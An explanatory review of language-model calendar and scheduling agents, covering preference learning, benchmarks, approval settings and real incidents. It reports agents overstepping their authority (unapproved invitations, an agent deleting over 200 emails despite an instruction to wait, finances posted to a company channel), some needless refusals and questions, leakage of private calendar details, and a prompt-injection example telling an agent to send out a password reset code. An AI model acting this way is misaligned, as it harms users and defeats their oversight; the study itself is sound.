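Kozierok and Maes's agents exchanged ratings only on behalf of simulated people, so the ratings couldn't offend anyone. The Electric Elves researchers ran into the problem in their own office. Their 2008 retrospective describes importance ratings that leaked, agents that revealed their users' whereabouts, and users who hid refusals behind their agents.

A good secretary also knows which visitors the boss would rather avoid, but can keep this vague and rarely has to write it down as a number. A program must have such a number to weigh one person's convenience against another's.

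Location was harder to do without, because Friday needed some idea of where its user was to predict whether she would be late. The other people at the meeting needed only an estimate such as "fifteen minutes late" to decide whether to get coffee, and Friday could have sent that without saying where she was. Even a delay reveals something, though, and months of them could show colleagues a good deal about somebody's mornings.

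Friday's refusals, however, give its user some privacy, because a colleague can't easily tell whether the user chose to refuse, Friday predicted the refusal, or Friday made a mistake. This spares people some awkward conversations. But if users blame their agents for refusals they wanted themselves, their colleagues will think the agents are less competent than they are, and may be slower to trust their own agents.

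The project's own members recounted these incidents and gave no figures for how often they happened. The group was small, and its members knew each other and the software well. In a company where people compete for promotion, a leaked rating would probably do more harm, and people would probably be more tempted to hide behind an agent. Shneiderman had worried that people would have to answer for decisions they hadn't controlled, and some of the Elves' users found that an agent also let them avoid responsibility for their own decisions.

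## Do language-model agents learn scheduling preferences better?

CAP, the MIT agent and PTIME could learn only in terms of the features their designers had given them. A large language model doesn't have that limit because it is trained on an enormous amount of text. It can act on "not Thursdays, I drive the carpool" even though its designers never defined a feature for carpools.

Users can make requests to language-model agents in their own words. *ScheduleMe* (2025) describes an assistant in which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini interprets each request, prompts the user to explain anything unclear, and directs other components to add, change or delete events in Google Calendar. Calendar.help had relied on paid workers for much of this interpretation.

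A language model also starts with a good deal of knowledge about offices, for example that a board meeting usually matters more than a CV workshop, whereas CAP had to learn such things from meetings. A language model can store what it learns as sentences, such as "keeps Friday afternoons free", which a user can read and correct far more easily than PTIME's 28 weights.

None of this guarantees that the model will work out what a particular user wants. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which a program has to infer from behaviour. Language models are much better with explicit preferences.

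### Following a preference the user has stated

*I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed work on stated scheduling preferences. It begins with a diary study of 64 employees at a large technology company. For each meeting, participants wrote a request as if to a chat program, looked at the times an ordinary calendar tool suggested, and wrote what they would have preferred. Of the 114 requests, 57% left out the meeting's length, 28% gave no time frame and 4% didn't name the attendees.

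Just over half of the 211 preferences collected concerned the time or day. Participants also noted what their calendars were missing, such as a child to pick up, a colleague's real working hours, or whether a block on someone's calendar was a meeting or time reserved for work. A program that learns only from calendar entries doesn't have this information, however good its model is.

The researchers then built MeetMate, in which a language model translates each stated preference into a short piece of Python code. The code checks a possible meeting time and returns 1 if the time satisfies the preference and 0 if it doesn't. A separate program picks the time with the highest total:

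$$t^*=\arg\max_t\sum_i w_i f_i(t)$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the result of the *i*-th check and *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight. The language model writes the checks and ranks them by importance. Ordinary code does the search because it is more reliable at it than the model.

MeetMate sets the weights so that a more important preference always beats any number of less important ones. With three preferences, weights of 4, 2 and 1 would do this, because a time that satisfies only the first scores 4 and a time that satisfies the other two scores 3. These weights can't represent a user who would give up her first preference to get the other two. MeetMate also treats each preference as either met or not met, so if she asks for a meeting after eleven, 10:45 scores the same as 8:00 on that preference. PTIME could represent both partial satisfaction and trade-offs, but only for its seven criteria,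 while MeetMate accepts a far wider range of preferences.

Lawless and colleagues tested the translation by comparing the model's code with code that programmers had written for preferences from the diaries. GPT-4's code ran 97% of the time. When it ran, about 96% of the meeting times it accepted satisfied the preference, and it accepted 94% of the meeting times that did. These are good results for a model from 2023, and current models write much better code.

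That test covered only preferences that MeetMate had the data to handle. GPT-4 was less accurate at recognising which preferences those were, at about 80%. When one user asked to meet between two and three because it would be sunny in Seattle, MeetMate refused because it had no weather data, although it only needed to check the hour.

### Preferences that emerge in conversation

Ten of the diary participants later used MeetMate to arrange meetings at an imaginary company. One said throughout the session that they just wanted the first available time, but objected to a 5 pm slot because the working day had started at seven. Another wanted a fifteen-minute break after two hours of meetings, but on reflection would skip it if the rest of the day was free or one of the meetings only required listening.

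Like Helen in the SRI team's sample dialogue, both noticed these preferences only when they had a suggestion to react to. Conversation makes it easy to collect such reactions, but it doesn't show which of them will still apply next month. Lawless and colleagues cite psychology research finding that people often construct their preferences while deciding. An assistant that saved every remark as a standing preference would soon accumulate many preferences its user no longer held. MeetMate used the remarks only for the meeting being scheduled, though some participants wanted it to learn from what they had done before.

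The language model made 14 errors during these sessions. In six of them it wrote faulty code, including a check for "after 11am" that accepted only earlier times. In two others it interpreted a word differently from the user, for instance by starting the afternoon at noon when the user meant one o'clock. Participants couldn't see the code, so they had trouble telling whether MeetMate had misunderstood them or couldn't do what they asked. One participant wrote the same preference in four different ways. Better models should make fewer coding errors, but better coding won't resolve differences over what words like "afternoon" mean.

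Later work has improved other parts of the conversation. *Togedule* (Song, Ashktorab and Malone, 2025) uses GPT-4 to adjust the meeting times each person sees as other people's answers come in, so that later respondents don't have to consider times that have no real chance of working. In controlled experiments with 48 attendees and 18 organisers, attendees found it less mentally demanding than messages or a shared calendar, and organisers made faster and better decisions. Togedule works from the availability people enter for one meeting and isn't designed to learn their general preferences.

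### A year of conflicting meetings

*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can infer a user's preferences from a long series of decisions. In each conflict in its test, CalConflictBench, five events overlap and the model has to accept one and decline the other four. The model then learns what the user chose and moves on to the next conflict. The test has ten synthetic users, each with a year-long calendar and 104 conflicts.

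The researchers interviewed people in research laboratories and technology companies, then wrote a set of priorities for each type of job, such as meeting deadlines or looking after junior staff. The model gets the organisation chart, people's responsibilities, the five events, and up to 20 of the user's earlier decisions, but not these priorities.

In one example, a PhD student has to choose between a daily planning meeting, an equipment check, a session on data-processing code, a reading group and a CV workshop. The correct answer is the equipment check, because poorly calibrated equipment could ruin the next experiment. Someone who knows how laboratories work could guess this without knowing the student.

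The table shows the percentage of wrong choices for some of the models. The last column compares the first and final quarters of the year. A 10% reduction would mean, for instance, that the error rate fell from 40% to 36%.

| Model | First conflict | First 25 | All 104 | Reduction over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42 | 39 | 35 | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 36 | 38 | 35 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 40 | 38 | 9% |
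| GPT-5-nano | 30 | 42 | 41 | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44 | 46 | 45 | −3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 66 | 66 | 65 | −3% |

Even the weakest model in the table did better than random choice, which would be wrong 80% of the time. But most of that advantage was already present at the first conflict, when the models had seen little or none of the user's behaviour. The first-conflict figures are rough because they cover only ten conflicts, one per user. The models were mainly applying general knowledge of offices, and a year of feedback improved their choices very little.

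Li and colleagues showed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the last 1, 5, 10 or 20 decisions and found that more history didn't steadily improve its performance. When they prompted a model to restate the earlier decisions and reason about them before choosing, errors were 16% more frequent at the end of the year than at the start.

A shortage of evidence probably isn't the whole explanation. Each decision shows that the user preferred one event to four others, so 20 decisions provide 80 comparisons. Oh and Smith's support vector machine learned a simulated user's priorities well from 10 to 15 decisions, but they had given it the right features. A language model has to identify those features itself from titles and attendee lists.

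### Training a model to keep notes

Li and colleagues' remedy, PEARL, gives the model a small memory and trains it to use that memory. The memory holds at most ten notes of up to 350 characters, each about how the user decides. At each conflict, the model can read and rewrite the notes before choosing. The space limit forces the model to summarise, so it doesn't have to work out the same preference from a long record every time.

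The training uses reinforcement learning, so the model earns a reward for each decision. After conflict *t* in a series of *N*, the reward is

$$r_t=\lambda_f F_t+\lambda_a A_t+\frac{t}{2N}R_t+\frac12\left(1-\frac tN\right)M_t$$

*F<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the answer is in a valid format, *A<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the model chose the right event, and *M<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if it used the memory. The researchers fixed the weights *λ<sub>f</sub>* and *λ<sub>a</sub>* in advance. *R<sub>t</sub>* depends on where the model ranked the right event among the five. It is 1 for first place, 0.75 for second and 0 for last.

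Training used series of 20 conflicts, and the last two weights change over each series. At the fifth conflict, the weight on using the memory is 0.375 and the weight on ranking is 0.125. By the fifteenth, the two values have swapped. The model is therefore rewarded more for taking notes early on, when it knows little about the user, and more for ranking well later. It gets the memory reward whether or not its notes are true, so false notes reduce its total reward only when they lead to worse decisions.

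The model made eight attempts at each series. Training compared each attempt with the average of all eight at the same point in the series, because a mistake at the second conflict is much more excusable than the same mistake at the nineteenth.

Li and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models they had tested. They also tried the memory without training, and ordinary supervised training on examples with correct answers.

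| Version of Qwen3-4B | Error rate over 104 conflicts | Reduction over the year |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.45 | −3% |
| Memory only | 0.41 | 5% |
| Supervised training | 0.27 | 33% |
| PEARL | 0.12 | 76% |

The small model with PEARL made about a third as many mistakes as GPT-5 without it. The memory alone helped little, so the model evidently had to learn what to write down and how to use it. PEARL was the only version whose errors fell steeply over the year, which is good evidence that it was learning about each user.

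It doesn't account for the whole gain, though. With an average error rate of 12% and a reduction of 76%, a steady decline would run from about 19% in the first quarter to 5% in the last. Even if all the improvement had come immediately after the first quarter, the rate in that quarter could hardly have been above 28%, while the untrained model's was about 46%. Some of this early advantage may come from learning quickly about the user, but some probably came from training on similar people.

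The same data generator produced the training and test users, so PEARL could learn during training what kinds of priorities the generator assigns and how it turns them into choices. With a new test user, PEARL then only had to find out which of these priorities applied, whereas real users' priorities don't come from a preset list.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their users follow rules tied to their jobs, and that real decisions also depend on mood, tiredness, personal relationships and urgent work that isn't on the calendar. As with the synthetic users who tested PLIANT, there is always one right answer and the user always recognises it. In the researchers' example of the models' mistakes, a doctor's appointment conflicts with a meeting about a moderately serious technical failure. GPT-5 chose the doctor, while Qwen3-32B chose the meeting, which was scored as wrong. Most people would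 probably agree with that scoring, but some engineers would readily postpone a routine check-up, and their assistants would need to know that.

### Why these scores can't be compared with CAP's

GPT-5 was right 65% of the time on CalConflictBench and CAP's suggestions were right 47% of the time, but their tasks were too different for this to show that GPT-5 is better at learning preferences. GPT-5 picked from a list of five events that always included the right one, while CAP had to produce the exact room, length, day or hour without a list. Random choice would be right 20% of the time on GPT-5's task and far less often on most of CAP's.

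CAP's score also comes from two real people, who may not have cared whether they met at two or three, whereas the synthetic users always had a preference. GPT-5 had an organisation chart, a description of everybody's responsibilities and what it had learned about offices in training, while CAP had to learn almost everything from past meetings.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy to set up. A current language model could predict each meeting in CAP's published data using only the meetings before it, as Blum's program did. The result would apply only to a professor's calendar from the early 1990s.

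### Newer models and real people's habits

The models in Li and colleagues' tests date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on the habits of 42 real people. The participants kept logs of their daily lives for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences in areas such as work, food and travel. The models then had to predict the answers. This requires them to infer preferences that the logs don't state, although it isn't a scheduling test.

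With no information about the participant, the models averaged 34.8%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The full log raised the average to 47.2%, and the best result from a log alone was 55.0%. Adding the participant's description of herself to the log raised the average by another 3.5 points. When the researchers also supplied a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers, GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 70.0%.

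So records of behaviour do help current models, but they leave a lot unexplained. The scores may somewhat overstate how well the models do, because the researchers planted clues to the survey answers in synthetic events, which made up about half of each log. Without those events, four of the models scored 2 to 11 points lower. The scores may also understate the models' performance, because the scoring treats a person's answers as perfectly reliable, and few people would answer a hundred such questions identically a month later.

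In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell which details it should infer and which it has to ask about. They gave seven models an invented person's phone history, containing 3,051 events, and 130 incomplete requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The models could identify the restaurant from the history, but they had to ask the user, played by another language model, for the time and the size of the party.

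The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation. It got 76.3% of the details it could infer right, but only 51.3% of those it needed to ask about. It asked for only 44% of the details it could get no other way. It completed 47.7% of the tasks without a mistake. Adding a separate step for asking questions improved the results but also produced more unnecessary questions.

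The 76.3% is encouraging compared with the CalConflictBench results, but the inference was easier. Where the history gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference, the researchers revised it until the preference was clear, which doesn't happen with real calendars.

### What should go into the memory?

A language model can take in a far longer record than CAP's 180 meetings, but it may not use the relevant parts. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that even capable models follow preferences less well as the record gets longer and as people express their preferences less directly. Applying a preference to a new kind of situation is even harder.

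Preference drift also remains a problem. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about 100 synthetic people with calendars and messages. The cheaper models, which a company might run all day as a personal assistant, were right less than 60% of the time when a fact about the person had changed. In most of their failures, they left out something about the person's current situation. They were also inconsistent, answering fewer than one in ten of these questions correctly in all three runs. A user would find such an assistant hard to predict even if her preferences never changed.

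Keeping notes updated may handle changing preferences better than searching old records. For one user in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a memory that kept a running summary crossed out the spicy food and pork the user no longer wanted and added a new preference for Cantonese dishes. A memory that retrieved individual past records tended to bring back outdated ones. This is a single example about food, but it supports PEARL's approach of rewriting a few notes.

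Notes can also be wrong from the start. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches without checking first. The user changes the subject and never replies. If the memory stores "decline sales pitches", the assistant may later treat its own suggestion as an instruction from the user. CAP similarly counted every unchanged suggestion as the user's choice. Its errors affected only later suggestions, but this one could lead the assistant to turn away a caller the user wanted to hear from.

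The researchers tested this with pairs of histories that differed only in whether the user had accepted the offer. The model had to act in one case and ask in the other. Across four memory systems and four of the cheaper current models, the best combination got both cases right in only 23% of pairs. Models given the complete conversation did no better, so lost detail in the notes wasn't the only cause. When the researchers explicitly recorded whether the user had accepted each offer, one model's score rose from 9% to 34%.

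Chen and colleagues argue that a person's preference does not by itself give an assistant permission to act on it. Someone may dislike sales pitches and still want to decline each one herself, so a note that reads "dislikes sales pitches" could be accurate without justifying any action.

### No test on real calendars yet

Nobody appears to have published a field study that measures how well a language-model agent learns people's preferences from their own calendars. The closest work is *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent that helps organise seminars and turns the organiser's corrections into written rules. For example, if a speaker asks to appear by Zoom and no rule covers this, the agent asks the organiser. If she agrees, it adds a rule that allows Zoom for later speakers too. She can read and edit the rules, so she can correct this one if she only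 meant to make an exception for one famous professor.

In a laboratory study, ten people used the agent on two consecutive days with simulated speakers. Their average effort rating fell from 3.20 to 1.88 out of 7, and some said they had fewer edits to make the second time. Practice could explain part of these changes, since everyone did the same kind of task twice and there was no comparison group.

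Two organisers also used the agent for three real events, over 4, 7 and 12 days, with live email to real speakers. They found it useful, and one said it had saved a lot of time. Both had to keep revising their rules because people behaved in ways that hadn't come up in the simulations. The organisers approved every action before it took effect, so their decisions could have shown how often the agent's proposals matched what they wanted, but Long and colleagues don't report this. The rules were about how to run an event, so the trials don't show whether the agent could have learned which of their own meetings the organisers would give up.

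## How do people and language-model agents share control of a calendar today?

The DoubleAgents organisers approved everything, but commercial agents with access to real email and calendars let users decide how much to approve. Between late August and late November 2026, the help pages for Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Spark described rules that depended mainly on the type of action and its risk. LookOut's decisions also depended on how likely the user was to want the action.

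### When each agent asks

Claude can create, change and delete events, answer invitations and send email. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, it needs the user's explicit approval for each action by default. In Auto mode it acts without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users who want to approve such actions themselves can choose Manual mode.

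OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels, though not every account or app offers all of them:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes a change.
- **Allow read actions:** It reads freely but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** It also makes low-risk changes by itself. This level applies if no other setting overrides it.
- **Allow all actions:** It does anything the app supports without asking.

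OpenAI says an action may need more review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Its examples include sending an invitation and creating, editing or deleting a record. These could cover nearly every change to a calendar, but because OpenAI says only that such actions "may" need review, users can't tell which changes will prompt a question. PTIME's users had the same trouble with settings whose effects they couldn't see.

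On some personal accounts, the card that asks for approval also offers "Always allow". A user who is tired of questions can turn them off with one click, probably without thinking hard about the consequences.

Gemini Spark can answer invitations, schedule and move meetings, and cancel events. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, the agent is designed to ask before certain actions, including sending messages and modifying the user's data, but it can make bulk changes to private to-do items without confirmation. Users can also have it run tasks at set times or in response to an event, such as a delayed flight. Google warns that users may not be able to stop a mistake if a scheduled task runs while they are offline, and Electric Elves also had to plan for users being absent.

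### Undoing an action and seeing what the agent has learned

To undo a calendar change made by Gemini Spark, the user follows a link in its confirmation message and changes the event back by hand. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides don't describe an undo button for calendar changes. Restoring a cancelled event doesn't guarantee that the meeting will happen, because a guest who received the cancellation may have agreed to meet someone else at that time.

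The permissions a user sets are also separate from the preferences an agent learns. If a ChatGPT user has turned on Memory, the feature that carries information between conversations, OpenAI may use some of what it reads in her connected Google apps to personalise later answers. App permissions don't control Memory, so ChatGPT may still remember what it learned from her calendar after she restricts access to it. Calendar data that Claude retrieves stays with the chat, and the user can delete it by deleting the chat. Gemini Spark lets users supply "skills", reusable instructions for particular jobs. A skill could hold a stated scheduling preference, but it wouldn't show the user everything the agent had inferred about her.

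The permission settings apply to apps, accounts, tools or kinds of action. A user can't use them to set the rule "ask me before moving anything with my boss", which PTIME's designers wanted users to be able to do. She can type that rule to any of the three agents, but then she depends on the model to remember and follow it.

### Do people read what they approve?

Most of the evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding, from February 2026, that new users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. That share rises as users gain experience, but they don't interrupt the agent much more often.

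Growing trust is one explanation. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's account, adds that some people may be changing the default to suit them as they get to know the product. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it, which would raise the average among those who stayed.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people who repeatedly click "approve" eventually stop paying close attention to what they are approving, and gives this as a reason for skipping approvals.

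*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, found that 57% followed the coding agent's output and intervened when necessary. How much autonomy they allowed depended far more on the developer than on the activity. When asked what would persuade them to allow more, developers often wanted ways to limit the agent and see what it was doing. Those who inspected line-by-line changes to the code also reviewed the agent's actions more closely, perhaps because they had something concrete to check. A calendar agent could show a similar before-and-after view of the week.

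*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often people step in, when they do so, how much of the work they then do themselves, and whether they hand control back. For a calendar, these measures would distinguish a user who corrects a date and lets the agent continue from one who gives up and books the meeting herself.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed each action automatically. Members of the third group each wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading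 private information.

The standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than approving everything by hand, and 14.5 points fewer than the automatic review. The rule-writers wrote four rules each, 140 in total, so there were 35 of them. Together they faced 245 unwanted actions, of which 148 (60%) went through. The reported differences imply that roughly 40% went through when people approved each action and 46% when the model reviewed them.

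The rules themselves allowed few unwanted actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 unwanted actions went ahead because a person approved them when asked. Yan's groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why the rule-writers approved so many requests. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already filtered out the bad ones. The rules reduced the number of questions from 18 to about 11 per person, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

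People would probably be more careful with their own calendars than with a simulated day. By default, Claude has users approve every action by hand, but they may still miss actions they didn't ask for.

### Do agents know when to ask?

The approval settings matter less if an agent recognises the limits of its instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using 286 tasks based on 44 real cases. Four models each attempted every task under six combinations of software and reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. Nothing technical prevented the agents from overstepping. A simulated user answered the agents' questions but didn't volunteer where the limits were.

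The agents did something outside their instructions in 19.2% of runs. The best combination of model, software and effort overstepped in 10.5% and the worst in 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, the agents overstepped only slightly less often when doing so would cause direct harm (17.9%) than when it would be harmless (20.8%).

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't. If these two groups cover all the runs, the agents consulted the user in a little under a third of them. The difference may overstate the benefit of asking, because the agents chose when to ask, and some tasks may have made it easier both to ask and to stay within bounds.

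In a scheduling test reported in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), ten models each made four attempts to arrange a meeting for a user named Priya. In 19 of the 40 attempts, the agent did something she hadn't authorised. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw that the scheduling software marked a calendar invitation as "recommended" and a summary as "not saved". It treated both as unfinished work, so it sent invitations in Priya's name to people outside her organisation and saved the summary. It then reported both steps and offered to post to Slack.

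The researchers added those prompts to the software to tempt the agents, so 19 in 40 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The mistake is believable, though, because a helpful assistant might guess, perhaps correctly, that Priya wanted the invitations sent. But she might have wanted to confirm the time first, or to leave out somebody who had voted on it, and the agent's honest report came too late to help. Chen and colleagues' distinction between a preference and permission to act on it applies here.

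Agents can also ask too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described. In 81 reports, the agent asked needless questions, and in 276 it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. People are surely more likely to complain online about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question, so these counts don't show that agents ask too little three times as often as too much. The phone-history test in iPrefBench is better evidence that agents ask too little.

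### The instruction that disappeared

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

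The agent had probably understood her instruction, since it had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. The main inbox was much larger. When a conversation grows too long for a model to handle, an agent may compress the earlier part into a summary, a step known as compaction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the instruction to wait was lost during compaction. (The database says the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while news reports say it succeeded.)

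Lost context was the immediate cause of the deletions, but they went through because there was no enforced confirmation step. If separate software had blocked every deletion until Yue pressed a button, it wouldn't have mattered whether her instruction was still in the model's context. Electric Elves enforced its users' prohibitions this way, so they didn't depend on Friday's memory.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). But she had watched the agent succeed on a small job before trusting it with a larger one, as Kozierok and Maes expected a sensible user to do. Her test didn't reveal the problem because the small inbox never created the conditions that caused the failure. A calendar agent might likewise work well for a month and then lose an instruction during the first very busy week.

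Whether users can stop an agent also depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found five where users couldn't easily intervene between sending a request and the agent finishing. Some business platforms only let users stop all agents at once, not individual ones.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted the failures in 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds. All 12 occurred both when users took part in each step and when agents worked mostly alone, but here too the set-up affected what people could still stop or undo. The incidents came from public databases, which mostly collect cases that reached the news, so they can't show how common each kind is.

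### What agents reveal to each other

The agents at MIT and in Electric Elves exchanged numbers and short standard messages. Language-model agents can negotiate in ordinary sentences, which gives them more ways to reveal private information. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 time slots and have to arrange five meetings, one after another, with three participants in each. Many slots already hold errands or earlier meetings. The agents can move some of these, but each move carries a penalty that only that calendar's agent can see.

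Some of the private entries are highly sensitive, such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic. The researchers observed no agent revealing this kind of detail, which the agents had instructions not to share with anyone outside the event. This is good evidence that models can follow such a rule when nobody is pressing them to break it, but it doesn't show how they would behave without the rule.

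The agents did reveal when their users were busy. Zou and colleagues measured this by how far each message exchange moved another agent's beliefs away from complete uncertainty:

$$\text{leakage}=\sum_k\left|b_k-0.5\right|$$

Here *b<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that the observing agent assigns to slot *k* being occupied. If the agent becomes 90% sure that two slots are taken and 80% sure that another is free, the leakage is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1. After each round, the researchers asked the agents what they believed and counted only changes toward the truth. A separate model that read the messages found more leakage, so the scores are probably too low and are most useful for comparing models.

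The table covers the games where some commitments were more disruptive to move than others. Avoidable disruption is the amount by which the disruption from an agent's moves exceeded its share in the best possible schedule.

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable disruption | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 8.6 |
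| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 3.5 |

In general, models that revealed more information scheduled more meetings. Zou and colleagues also ran conventional scheduling programs on the same tasks and found a sharper trade-off. When every participant sent the organiser the full cost of every slot, the program scheduled all the meetings. A program tuned to disclose as little as possible leaked nothing by the researchers' measure but scheduled only 49% of the meetings.

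The kind of information an agent keeps private matters, as well as the amount. GPT-5.4 Mini offered times about as often as the other models but mentioned its user's inconvenience or constraints far less, 6.3% of the time compared with 29.2%. Its teammates therefore had little information about which requests were a nuisance, and the burden of rescheduling was very uneven. An agent could avoid this by saying "Tuesday would be difficult" without giving a reason. Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and had the most even burden, so keeping a user's calendar private doesn't have to make the result unfair.

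CalBench's agents never needed the private descriptions to do their job, but an assistant at work often does need sensitive material. In one scenario from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an assistant has to invite another company to a meeting and summarise the notes from the previous one. The notes mention possible legal action against the guests. Writing the summary while keeping that part from half the people invited is much harder than leaving out a private description that the task doesn't require.

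Leaving out sensitive words may not be enough either. *MNC* (2026) points out that the pattern of someone's unavailability can reveal the reason for it. A colleague might guess why somebody is never free at four on Thursdays even if no agent mentions therapy. The paper proposes that agents send each other only what the recipient needs for its part of the task. For a meeting, that could be a single workable time instead of every hour the user has to avoid.

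An agent can also send a correct message to the wrong people. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case from October 2026, in which Shane Mac, who runs a software company, had an agent prepare a monthly report on his personal finances. Mac gave it read-only access to his bank accounts and told it to report only to him, in a chat named "My Personal Exec Team". The agent instead posted his balance and largest expenses in his company's "Exec-team" channel.

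The agent made the wrong choice because the names were similar, but it could reach the company channel only because Mac's agents shared their connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reports that the agents ran on one cloud computer. Read-only access protected the money in the accounts but did not control where the information went. In response, Mac disconnected everything, including his calendars.

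Some products now check with the user at this point. When a user in a shared channel first asks Anthropic's Claude to do a task that needs her personal connections, Claude shows her a prompt that nobody else can see. She can choose Auto mode, in which Claude checks with her before posting anything that looks sensitive, or closer review. This arrangement would help only if Claude recognises what is sensitive and the user notices which channel she is in.

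### Messages from strangers

A calendar agent also reads text by people its user has never met, such as emails and the descriptions in invitations. Some of that text may contain instructions meant for the agent, which the user may not be able to see. This form of attack is called prompt injection. The MIT agent treated the words in an invitation only as keywords, so a stranger could at worst make a meeting look more important than it was. A language model receives its user's instructions as text too, and it can wrongly follow a stranger's instructions.

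OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of an agent that checks the user's calendar and email to book a group dinner. While looking for restaurants, it reads a malicious comment with instructions to find a password reset code in the user's Gmail and send it to another website. OpenAI and Google both have their agents ask for confirmation before certain important actions, and both warn that their safeguards don't remove the risk. In the dinner example, confirmation works only if the user notices that the request has nothing to do with dinner.

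Agents can overstep under pressure from ordinary tasks as well as from attacks. In comparable runs tested by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped 23.5% of the time when the pressure came from ordinary features of the task and 17.6% of the time when the run contained malicious instructions.
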